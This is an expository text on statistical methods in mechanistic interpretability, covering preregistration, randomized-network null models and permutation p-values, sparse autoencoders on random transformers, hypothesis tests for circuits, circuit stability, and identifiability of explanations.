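Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the fullest list of failed predictions. They study whether different models come to represent the world in similar ways. They call an experiment preregistered only if they recorded its predictions, evaluation settings and decision rules before running it. A table lists every preregistered prediction with its outcome, with failures in bold.

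One failure concerned a correction for similarity that arises by chance. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, larger models had seemed to resemble vision models more closely, but the correction reversed that trend, changing the correlation from 0.68 to −0.85. Before downloading any weights from the Pythia family, the team predicted that the correction would lower the correlation there by at least 0.10, but it fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. Under the plan, three further tests depended on this one succeeding, so the team did not run them as confirmatory tests.

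In the same table, one fixed rule wrongly gave the verdict "genuine global loss" for a trend that was still there, and the team marked that verdict as false as worded. Their public repository contains the plans, except for ten files withheld for now, so anyone can compare most of the predictions with the reported outcomes.

### Running the experiment first

A public registry works well for clinical trials partly because trials are hard to run in secret. An interpretability researcher working on a public model can run an experiment in secret, register a prediction an hour later and then run the experiment again. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), a study of how to shrink language models, reports two pilots that were run and judged within about 15 minutes. It states that the predictions were committed well before then, but the whole sequence could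 be completed within an hour.

Critics quoted in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* think pre-registration works where experiments are expensive, because the cost discourages people from trying many versions. They see little benefit when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The paper replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, since researchers can keep trying until something works and readers will never know. It compares the situation to meta-analysis, where the studies already exist and anyone can reanalyse them endlessly, yet researchers widely endorse PROSPERO, a registry for literature reviews.

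The reply is right that registration is needed, since sixty analyses are a serious worry only because someone can run them all in an afternoon. But it doesn't show that registration prevents the problem, because meta-analysts can also look at the data before they register. When researchers can do this, registration mostly helps honest ones avoid fooling themselves, and does much less to convince a reader who suspects that they looked first.

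*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) registered a prediction about the geometry of SAE features in Google's Gemma model, and the result came out the opposite way. The paper argues that freezing the plan left no chance to keep looking until the answer changed. That is true of the registered analysis, but readers cannot tell from a frozen plan what anyone ran before writing it. The reversal is better evidence of good faith, since a researcher who had seen the result first would probably have registered the correct prediction.

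The date of the plan can also be in doubt. The compression study relies on git, a program that records successive versions of files, and calls its timestamp "a record, not a gate". The study says that nobody could revise a prediction afterwards without leaving evidence. That claim is too strong for a private repository, because git lets users set their own dates and rewrite the history before anyone else has a copy. The study also included a script meant to block publication without an earlier plan, but reports no evidence that the script was ever connected.

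*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) is more cautious about its 16 planning documents. It publishes a hash of each one (a short code that changes if the text changes) and a timestamp from the researchers' own computer. The researchers concede that no third party confirms those timestamps and that depositing the files later cannot prove when they wrote them.

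A third-party registry prevents researchers from changing a registered plan unnoticed. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) registered five hypotheses with OSF on 29 August 2026, before the confirmatory runs. The plan included a correction for multiple comparisons, which the researchers left out of their analysis code. They applied it later, found that no verdict changed, and reported the omission. Because OSF held the plan, they could not have quietly deleted the correction from it. However, OSF can only certify that a plan existed by a certain date.

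### Holding back models and data

Researchers can make it harder to look at results before registering a prediction by keeping some of the evidence out of their own reach. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive as language models train, reserves copies of a model trained from three new random seeds for testing predictions that are already registered. It reports that the researchers have never evaluated, inspected or plotted these copies. Readers have to take their word for this, so it would be more convincing if another group kept the copies until the plan was public.

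Researchers can hold back data in the same way. *Before the Choice* (2026) tested whether a probe could read information about an option that a language model had not chosen. The researchers developed the probe on one set of examples and locked away another. On the 293 pairs from the locked set used in the main comparison, the probe did little better than chance and far worse than a baseline that used the text and the model's observed choice. The researchers recorded the hypothesis as not met.

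A locked set works only once, so after seeing the results the team could no longer use it to select new methods. The failure may have occurred because the activations did not make the information accessible, or because the probe could not read it. Distinguishing between these explanations required another experiment, which the team presented as a new question rather than a second attempt to confirm the first.

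Pre-registration limits researchers' freedom to pick a favourable analysis, but it cannot fix a method that gives the wrong answer every time, even when predictions are tested on held-out data. If Makelov and colleagues had registered a prediction that their misleading direction in GPT-2 small would also work on new sentences, the prediction would have succeeded even though the direction was misleading.

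### Projects that begin without a hypothesis

Many interpretability projects start with open-ended exploration of a network's internals. Wang and colleagues could hardly have predicted the seven classes of attention heads they found. Supporters of pre-registration usually reply that researchers should explore freely and register only the confirmatory stage.

Chen compared a commercial scoring model with GPT-4 as a judge of explanations. After a pilot on 40 neurons, Chen fixed the main test and the wording of three possible outcomes before extending the study to 400 neurons. The commercial model's average score was 0.197, against 0.160 for GPT-4. It also did better than GPT-4 on 232 of the 360 neurons outside the pilot, so the result did not depend on the pilot neurons that had suggested it.

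*Not One Belief* (2026) pre-registered two hypotheses for its pilot, and both failed. The first was that a probe would predict better than a model's stated confidence whether the model answered correctly after misleading persuasion. The probe's advantage was only 0.06, with an interval that included zero. The second was that stated confidence would rise under persuasion, but it fell by 0.17. The study continued, as its plan allowed, and labelled all later work exploratory except two studies that were registered separately.

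A registered report would be harder to fit into this kind of work, since journal review could take months for an experiment that might take an afternoon. Writing a short plan for the confirmatory stage takes much less time. Wang and colleagues could have explored the indirect-object circuit as they did, then registered a plan before running the completeness test. In it, they would have needed to specify a threshold for the gap, how they would search for the worst set of heads, and how long they would search.

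## How can a finding be tested against a network that lacks the mechanism?

A threshold fixed in advance is useful only if researchers know what score they would get if there were nothing to find. Suppose a plan requires a probe to reach 70% accuracy. Passing means little if a probe also reaches 68% on a copy of the network with random weights.

### A dead salmon and an untrained language model

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Researchers analyse such scans by dividing the brain into small volumes (voxels) and testing whether the signal in each one changes with the task. Using standard methods of the time, the team found voxels that significantly predicted the emotional situations. The analysis had not corrected for the number of tests, so some voxels passed the test by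 chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it contained no learned information about language, and ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it. They averaged each sentence's activations at every layer and summarized them with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Some components correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, at p < 0.05.

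The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. They don't expect their correlations to remain significant under it.

A probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, and luck is a less likely explanation here. A random network still responds to each word in a fairly consistent way, so the averaged activations retain some information about which words are in the sentence. A probe can then learn that "dreadful" usually appears in bad reviews, using information that comes from the text rather than from any useful processing by the network.

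The paper argues that interpretability claims are statistical and causal inferences from limited data, so researchers should report how uncertain their explanations are and test them against null models.

### The test, step by step

Adebayo and colleagues had already compared saliency maps from trained and randomized networks in 2018. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this kind of comparison into a significance test that works for any method with a numerical score:

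1. Choose a statistic T that measures how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Apply the method to the trained network and record the observed value of T.
3. Build B null models, for example by giving the same architecture B different sets of random weights.
4. Rerun the whole method on each null model and record T every time.
5. Compute p = (1 + number of null values ≥ observed value) / (B + 1).

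Suppose a researcher builds 99 random networks, and 3 of them score at least as high as the trained one. Then p = (1 + 3) / (99 + 1) = 0.04. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, its score would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100, so it would come in the top four 4% of the time. The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network itself. It also prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of random networks could justify.

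The fourth step is easy to do badly. A researcher who tried 12 layers in the trained network and reported the best one has to do the same in every random network. Otherwise the comparison favors the trained network, because only its score is the best of 12 attempts.

The paper overstates its case when it says that "no dead salmon artifacts can remain" if the null models have fully random weights. The formula guarantees only that a network with nothing to find will pass at most 5% of the time, so some artifacts can still get through.

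### Three probing results, before and after

The paper's appendix applies the test to three kinds of probe, each time with 100 randomized networks.

The researchers trained sentiment probes on 1,000 review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. The gap did widen in later layers.

The second set of probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, as earlier studies had found. When compared with random networks, only those middle layers remained significantly better, and the effects were much smaller. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the embeddings, the vectors that represent words when they enter the network, and survives a pass through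 random layers. Because a probe can use this information to beat guessing, it has to be compared with a random network to show what the trained layers added.

The third experiment repeated earlier work that had trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations, as possible evidence that the model contains something like a map. The researchers used Pythia-160M, a small open model, and built null models that kept its trained embeddings but randomized the layers above them. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and probes on the random layers explained about 38%. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than those on the random layers, and by the end of the network their score was about 25 standard deviations above the random average.

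That last number makes the effect sound larger than it is. If random networks all score nearly the same, even a small improvement is many standard deviations from their mean. Researchers should report the size of the improvement as well as the p-value.

### Choosing what to randomize

Fully random weights are only one option, and different null models answer different questions.

| Null model | What it removes | What it helps to find out |
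|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Everything the network learned | Whether training mattered at all |
| One block reinitialized | What that block learned | Whether the finding depends on that block |
| Activations randomly rotated | The link to particular neurons | Whether those neurons are special |
| Labels shuffled | The link between inputs and the property | Whether there is any association to find |
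| Early checkpoint | What the network learned later | When in training the result appeared |

Shuffling the labels would probably not have revealed the problem with the film-review probe. The random BERT's activations are related to sentiment through the words in the reviews, so the probe should do better with the correct labels than with shuffled ones. Showing that this relationship does not come from training requires a comparison with other random networks.

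Randomly rotating a network's activations changes what each neuron represents but preserves all the distances and angles between activations. This is useful for testing claims that individual neurons correspond to concepts. If the rotated neurons look just as meaningful, the original neurons were not special. Rotation does not test an ordinary linear probe, because a new probe trained on the rotated activations can undo it.

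Reinitializing one block could have exposed the misleading patching direction in GPT-2 small, since Makelov and colleagues found a stronger one in a layer with random weights. But in this null model, later blocks may receive activations unlike any in training, so a method may do worse because the network is broken, even if the randomized block had no special role.

Early checkpoints fit the p-value formula poorly because a training run leaves a limited number of them, and neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so they are not independent draws. It makes more sense to plot the score over the course of training.

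### Are 20 random networks enough?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a test does not need many null models, since 20 are enough to allow a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. This is correct for a single test, but the trained network must beat all 20 random networks to reach that value. If one matches it, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095.

Suppose the trained network scores higher than 98% of all possible random networks. The chance that it beats all 20 in a random sample is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so a test that requires this would miss a real difference about a third of the time. With 99 random networks, up to four could match or beat the trained network and p would still be no higher than 0.05, so it would pass about 95% of the time.

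Correcting for multiple tests requires many more null models. With 120 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/120 = 1/2,400. The smallest p-value the formula can give with B null models is 1/(B + 1), so the researcher needs at least 2,399 of them. Running all 120 tests on each would take nearly 288,000 analyses.

The same problem affects the paper's own experiments. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would lower the significance threshold to about 0.0042, and reaching it would take at least 239 random networks. With 100, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0099, so the middle layers' advantage on parts of speech could not have passed the correction, however large it was.

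A method that needs less compute is to run all 120 analyses on each null model and keep only the largest statistic. The researcher then compares every observed result with these maximum values. Each maximum comes from 120 analyses, any of which could score high by chance, so the comparison already allows for the number of tests. With 99 null models this takes 11,880 analyses, and even 20 null models would be enough to get a p-value below 0.05. The method also suits related tests, such as those on neighbouring layers, for which Bonferroni is stricter than necessary.

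The statistics must be on a common scale before taking their maximum, because accuracies and logit differences can't be compared directly. One solution is to express each result as the number of standard deviations above the null models' average for that analysis.

The compute needed for each draw also depends on the method. According to the paper, some null models take a single forward pass or less, and methods applied to a finished network don't require retraining it. But rerunning an SAE study means training a new SAE on every null model.

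### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison with a few kinds of random network and no p-value. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each SAE. They compared five versions of each model:

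- **Trained:** the finished model.
- **Step 0:** the model as it was before training.
- **Randomized:** new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, in every weight matrix.
- **Randomized except embeddings:** the same, but with the trained word vectors kept.
- **Control:** the trained model, with a fresh random vector in place of a word's embedding each time the word appears.

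The control removes any stable connection between a word and its activations, so its features should be impossible to explain.

For each SAE, the team sampled 100 features. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature from texts that activated it. The same model then saw texts with some words marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marks were in the right places. The scores for trained and random networks were far closer to each other than to the control's, which suggests that the trained network's explanations were not much better than those from the random networks.

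A flaw in the grading is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Chen later found that the layout of marked examples can reveal the answer, but the same leak should have helped the control as well. Heap and colleagues also found a similar pattern with a second scoring method, in which the judge decides whether a whole passage activates the feature.

The score was also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. The team trained tiny SAEs on the one-billion-parameter model, with far fewer features and only four active at a time instead of 32. These were clearly worse at reconstructing the activations, yet their explanations scored about as well as those from the full-sized SAEs.

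Part of the reason may be that random layers preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose an input is x = Dz + noise, where z is a long list of features that are mostly zero and D packs them into a shorter vector. A random weight matrix W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

The same sparse features z are still there, encoded by WD instead of D, so an SAE may be able to recover them even though the network has learned nothing. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which may create some of the apparent structure even when the network is random. In toy experiments, a small random network with such steps produced fairly sparse outputs from inputs with no sparse structure. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

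Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many distinct words activate each feature. In random networks, most features responded to one word or a handful, at every depth. One feature from a randomized 6.9-billion-parameter model had the explanation "Adjectives describing size, or nouns representing concepts", but the examples that activated it most strongly all contained the word "small". In the trained models, features became less tied to single words in later layers. Some features responded to many different words and still had explanations that scored well, a combination the researchers considered characteristic of trained networks.

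They therefore conclude that a high average score doesn't prove that an SAE has found something the network learned, since single-word features can produce the same average. They say the result does not imply that SAEs on trained models fail to find meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites the paper under its original, broader title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*.

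The study also shows that researchers need to specify what they mean by "a random network". On several measures, networks with resampled weights were closer to the trained model than step-0 networks were. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because resampling preserves the overall size of the weights, which training can change a great deal. A method's results on the trained model might therefore differ from its results on one kind of random network but not the other, and a paper that reports only one comparison could be reporting the easier test to pass.

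### What beating a random network leaves open

Rejecting this null hypothesis shows that training affected the score. The explanation might still be wrong, because a trained network differs from a random one in many ways, and any of them could raise T.

A model might have learned which country each place is in but nothing about where the countries are. Places in the same country tend to have similar coordinates, so the geography probe could learn an average position for each country and predict latitude and longitude reasonably well. It would probably do better than the same kind of probe trained on any random network. The p-value would be valid, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model contains a map.

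To separate the two explanations, researchers could check whether the probe distinguishes eastern from western towns within individual countries, including countries they left out of the probe's training data. They would also need an intervention to find out whether the model uses the information.

A failed test is just as easy to overinterpret. Simple information about the words may be enough for a random network to do well on the sentiment task, leaving little room for a trained one to do better. The failed sentiment probes therefore don't show that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. The paper suggests using a property that a linear probe cannot read directly from the words.

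*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting these artefacts "a low bar". It considers the deeper problem to be that several incompatible explanations may fit the same trained network.

### Random circuits in a trained model

A network with random weights is an awkward comparison for a circuit because it can't do the task. If GPT-2 small with random weights doesn't reliably assign "Mary" a higher probability than "John", a circuit has no behaviour to reproduce. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* by keeping the trained model. In most of their tests, they randomized the circuit or the connections added to it.

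They tested six circuits. Two were synthetic, built with a tool called Tracr that converts a short program into a transformer, so the true circuit is known. The other four came from earlier research:

- **Induction:** a two-layer model continues a repeated pattern, such as "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs".
- **Indirect object:** the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.
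- **Greater-than:** GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.
- **Docstring:** a four-layer model predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

Three of the tests were strict, and each null hypothesis stated that the circuit was ideal in some respect. For the equivalence test, the null hypothesis was that the circuit would outscore the full model on about half of inputs (between 40% and 60%). All four circuits from the literature failed. The indirect-object circuit did best, outscoring the model on 24% of inputs, while the induction circuit did so on 3%. The test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that scored slightly lower on every input would fail badly, while one with large errors in both directions could pass.

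In the independence test, the researchers removed the circuit and scored the rest of the model. If the circuit contained everything relevant to the task, these scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. The induction circuit passed, with p = 0.669. The other three circuits failed, so the rest of the model still carried some information related to the full model's performance on the task.

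Shi and colleagues used the minimality test to look for unnecessary connections in a circuit. They added random paths, which they assumed were useless, and measured how much the score changed when they removed one of the new connections. An original connection had to matter more than at least 90% of the random ones, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections tested. The induction circuit passed, and the indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed. About 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and about 50% in the greater-than circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. The paper reports conflicting results for the docstring circuit. The main results list it as passing, but the appendix says that it failed and that fewer than half of its connections were significantly different from random ones.

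A circuit passes each of the three strict tests when the researchers find no evidence against it, so a small or noisy dataset makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real problem. This matters for the induction circuit, whose dataset had only 40 text sequences.

### The more forgiving tests

The other two tests compare the circuit with random circuits from the same model. Their null hypothesis is that the circuit is no different from the random ones, and the circuit passes only if researchers reject that hypothesis, as with the random-network test.

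The sufficiency test compared the real circuit with 100 random circuits, each built by tracing paths from the model's inputs to its output. The null hypothesis was that the real circuit would be more faithful than a random one less than 90% of the time. To reject this at the 5% level, the real circuit had to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100. The test becomes harder to pass as the random circuits get larger, because they are more likely to contain the important connections.

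The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Although the indirect-object circuit failed every strict test, it was far more faithful than a random selection of connections. It is therefore a useful partial description, which is consistent with the results of Wang and colleagues' own tests.

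The last test, partial necessity, was whether removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model, including the circuit being tested.

Oddly, replacing all of GPT-2 small's activations with ones from an altered sentence did less damage than replacing only those in the indirect-object or greater-than circuit. The pattern disappeared when the researchers set activations to zero instead. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it, particularly when the replacement activations come from another sentence.

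| Test | Two synthetic | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| More faithful than random circuits of this size | Not reported | 30% of model | 90% of model | 90% of model | 30% of model |
| Removal worse than for random circuits from the whole model | Not reported | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

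The synthetic circuits are a check on the tests themselves, since a test that rejected a known true circuit would be faulty. However, they are a weak check on the equivalence test. Each synthetic circuit performs identically to its model, so neither ever outperforms the other, and Shi and colleagues could not run the test on them.

Shi and colleagues presented the tests at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and released software that can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics processor. They warned that researchers could still try different settings until a circuit passed, and that the results can change with the experimental setup.

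*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes these tests as the closest existing version of the practice it recommends, and proposes extending them to other methods. It also corrects how Shi and colleagues calculated the p-values for independence, which left out the extra 1 and so could be exactly zero. Its own experiments cover only probes, so its proposed test remains untried on circuits. A null model for circuits would have to perform the task by some other mechanism, which makes it much harder to build than a network with random weights.

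## Do repeated analyses give the same explanation?

Shi and colleagues tested finished circuits by comparing them with random ones. Their tests don't show whether the same search would find the same circuit using different sentences, or whether another circuit would explain the behaviour equally well.

In interpretability, an estimate can vary from run to run, or the evidence can fit several explanations equally well. These are separate problems, and collecting more of the same data helps only with the first. If a bathroom scale gives a slightly different reading each time someone steps on it, averaging many readings will give a good estimate of the person's weight. But if two people stand on a perfect scale together and it reads 150 kg, repeating the measurement won't show what either of them weighs.

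### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* divides the failures of interpretability methods into four types:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or researchers didn't correct for the number of tests. For example, a circuit might lose a third of its connections when researchers use a different sample of sentences.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. If a model represents the months as points on a circle, no single straight direction will capture them, however much data the researchers collect.
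- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as when a model runs two redundant circuits.
- **Mismatch between measure and claim:** researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another. For example, they show that a probe can read a property from the activations and report that the network computes it.

The paper's example of film reviews and an untrained BERT combines estimation error with a mismatch between measure and claim. Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and null models expose many mismatches. Non-identifiability is harder to deal with, and it is easy to confuse with estimation error because either could lead two teams to publish different circuits for the same behaviour.

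### Running the same search a hundred times

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how much circuits change when researchers repeat the search. Automated searches usually score every connection in the network on every sentence, average the scores over the dataset, and keep the connections with the highest averages.

The score comes from activation patching. For a connection e, a sentence x and an altered sentence x′, it is

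S(e) = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

Y measures the output, for example as a logit difference, and M is the signal that e carries. The score is the change in Y when e carries the signal from the altered sentence and everything else starts from the original sentence.

Calculating this exactly takes about two model runs per connection per sentence. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so 100 sentences would take about 6.5 million runs. Most researchers use a faster approximation called edge attribution patching (EAP). It multiplies the difference between the two signals by the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as the signal changes. A refined version called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

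The team studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on three tasks involving indirect objects, greater-than comparisons and subject-verb agreement. They ran the whole search on 100 bootstrapped versions of each dataset, made by drawing sentences from the original at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts.

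They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. They also recorded how often a circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Answers that differed from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences resampled | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
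| Prompts paraphrased | 0.799 | 15% |

If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.561 means they share about 72% of their connections. The rows are not quite comparable, because the team did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. On the five model-task combinations that all three rows cover, the average indices are about 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Resampling changed the circuits most, which is odd. A newly generated dataset is also a finite sample, so it should change a circuit at least as much as a resampled one, unless the new datasets were larger or more uniform. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism stays the same when the wording changes while individual connections vary with the sample, but this doesn't explain why the circuits varied less across the new datasets.

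The averages also cover a wide range of results. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, every resample gave the same circuit, while the index for greater-than in the instruction-tuned Llama was only 0.33. The Llama circuits for subject-verb agreement gave a different answer from the model at least 75% of the time. Instability matters less for circuits like these, because they should not be accepted as explanations even if they were stable.

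### Different settings, different circuits

The team then kept the data fixed and changed the settings of the search. In the instruction-tuned Llama, two versions of the search produced indirect-object circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.071. The circuits had only six and nine connections, and they shared one. Each circuit's output differed from the model's on 69% of inputs.

The greater-than task gives better evidence. The analysis found a circuit with 28 connections under one setting and one with 10 under another. The circuits shared only three connections, yet each agreed with the model on about 80% of inputs. A researcher who tried only one setting would have had no reason to suspect that a very different circuit did about as well.

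For the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the team varied many choices at once and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's connections appeared in any circuit, and about half of those appeared in fewer than 10% of the circuits. But four appeared in more than 80%. The circuits may share a stable core while their other connections vary, which the Jaccard index would not show because it counts every connection equally.

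The team attributes part of the instability to variation in the scores from sentence to sentence. When they calculated the scores exactly in GPT-2 small, a typical connection's score had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean. But these figures are for single sentences, and the search uses averages. Averaging over 100 independent sentences divides the spread by ten, so the average would be uncertain by about 5% with exact scores and somewhat over 10% with EAP. That could easily reorder connections near the cutoff, but it would rarely replace an important connection with a useless one. The team acknowledges that a few borderline connections may account for some of the variation.

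They recommend that researchers report the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 resamples, justify their settings, and check how the circuit changes with the type of intervention. They tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight model-task combinations in their own resampling results reaches it.

Méloux and colleagues say that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it. Some of the variation might disappear with more data or a better approximation, but if several circuits really fit equally well, the ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data.

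### One circuit, several scores

A circuit's score can change even when the circuit doesn't. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices that researchers make when they use ablation to measure faithfulness:

1. how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
2. whether to ablate a component, a connection or a whole path
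3. what value to put in its place
4. which word positions to ablate
5. whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a run on an altered sentence
6. whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices.

Wang and colleagues, for example, described the indirect-object circuit in terms of connections but measured its faithfulness by ablating whole heads. After ablating every head outside a circuit, the heads inside it can still pass information through connections that the explanation leaves out. Ablating individual connections removes those connections too, so it is a stricter test.

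The replacement value determines how much of the task the circuit has to perform. With average activations, the circuit only has to identify the right name, but with zeros it has to handle the grammar too. Miller and colleagues conclude that existing faithfulness scores reflect the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, and they call for more precise claims about what a circuit does.

The results differ because each ablation measures something different, not because of random error. They can all be correct, but they aren't interchangeable. A faithfulness of 87% when activations are replaced with their averages is little help in predicting the score when they are replaced with zeros.

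### Is there one circuit for each task?

Averaging over a dataset makes sense only if the model handles the examples in much the same way. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this assumption in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on five models and six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and school science questions. For each task, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples by keeping the top-scoring 10% of components. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

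The study measured consistency and specificity. Consistency is how much of a single example's circuit belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average accuracy it loses when another task's circuit is removed. If specificity is close to zero, the circuit is no more important to its own task than the other circuits are.

They did this with two search methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a different signal passed backwards through the network.

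| Circuit made of | Consistency (EAP-IG / RelP) | Specificity (EAP-IG / RelP) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.7 / 5.4 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent, but usually not specific to their tasks. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but they shared few neurons from one example to the next. A preliminary test with SAE features in one model gave results close to those for neurons.

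Changing the search method altered a circuit more than changing the task did. At the level of heads and layers, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Removing a whole MLP layer is likely to damage almost anything a model does, which would explain the lack of specificity. Li and Subramani also suggest that the sharing could be real, because models may reuse general-purpose components. The circuit found for addition might then be correct, but calling it "the addition circuit" would be misleading. But addition does have some components of its own. Removing those found only in its circuit reduced accuracy on addition by 95%, compared with 25% on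 the other tasks.

Differences between examples can also be real. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with an unrelated task, remembering which object was in which box. They scored faithfulness from 0, for a model with every component ablated, to 1, for the full model, although scores can fall outside this range. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on the box task. The box circuit scored 0.60 on the box task and 0.12 on addition.

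A single search on the mixed data found a circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. A researcher could not tell from those scores that the circuit combined two mechanisms. About 28% of its connections appeared in both of the original circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit.

A model may also use different mechanisms within what researchers consider one task. Rai and colleagues created variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the indirect-object sentences, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. It worked in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. The one-way results are ambiguous, because one variant's mechanism may include the other's. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of different mechanisms.

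To address this, the team groups examples with similar scores before searching for circuits. They treat the groups as hypotheses about which examples share a mechanism, and test them by checking whether each group's circuit works on the other groups.

### When does the evidence single out one explanation?

To say exactly when an explanation is unique, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines an interpretability task by three choices:

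- a distribution of queries, μ, which specifies the questions the explanation must answer and how much each one counts
- a class of admissible explanations, E, such as all circuits or all linear probes
- an error measure, D, which specifies how to score a wrong answer

A query might be "What would the model output if this head's activation were zero?" The quality of an explanation e is its average error over the queries:

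L(e) = average over q drawn from μ of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest L, ignoring differences the researchers have declared unimportant. Researchers already make all three choices, often without saying so. For example, when they measure a circuit's faithfulness, the explanations are circuits and the query is what happens when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

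The paper illustrates the problem with a tiny network. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is A OR B, which is 1 if either component is 1. The output therefore always equals X.

The four possible circuits are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. To test {A}, researchers set B to 0 and check whether the output is still right. It is, because A OR 0 equals A, which equals X. The circuit {B} passes for the same reason, and {A, B} passes because there is nothing to ablate. Only the empty circuit fails, since it always outputs 0. Three explanations are therefore perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied.

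More data won't break the tie, but more queries will. Researchers can intervene on A or B in the full network and compare the result with what each circuit predicts:

| Intervention | Full network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 0 | X | **0** | X | X |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | **0** | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | **X** | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | **X** | 1 | 1 |

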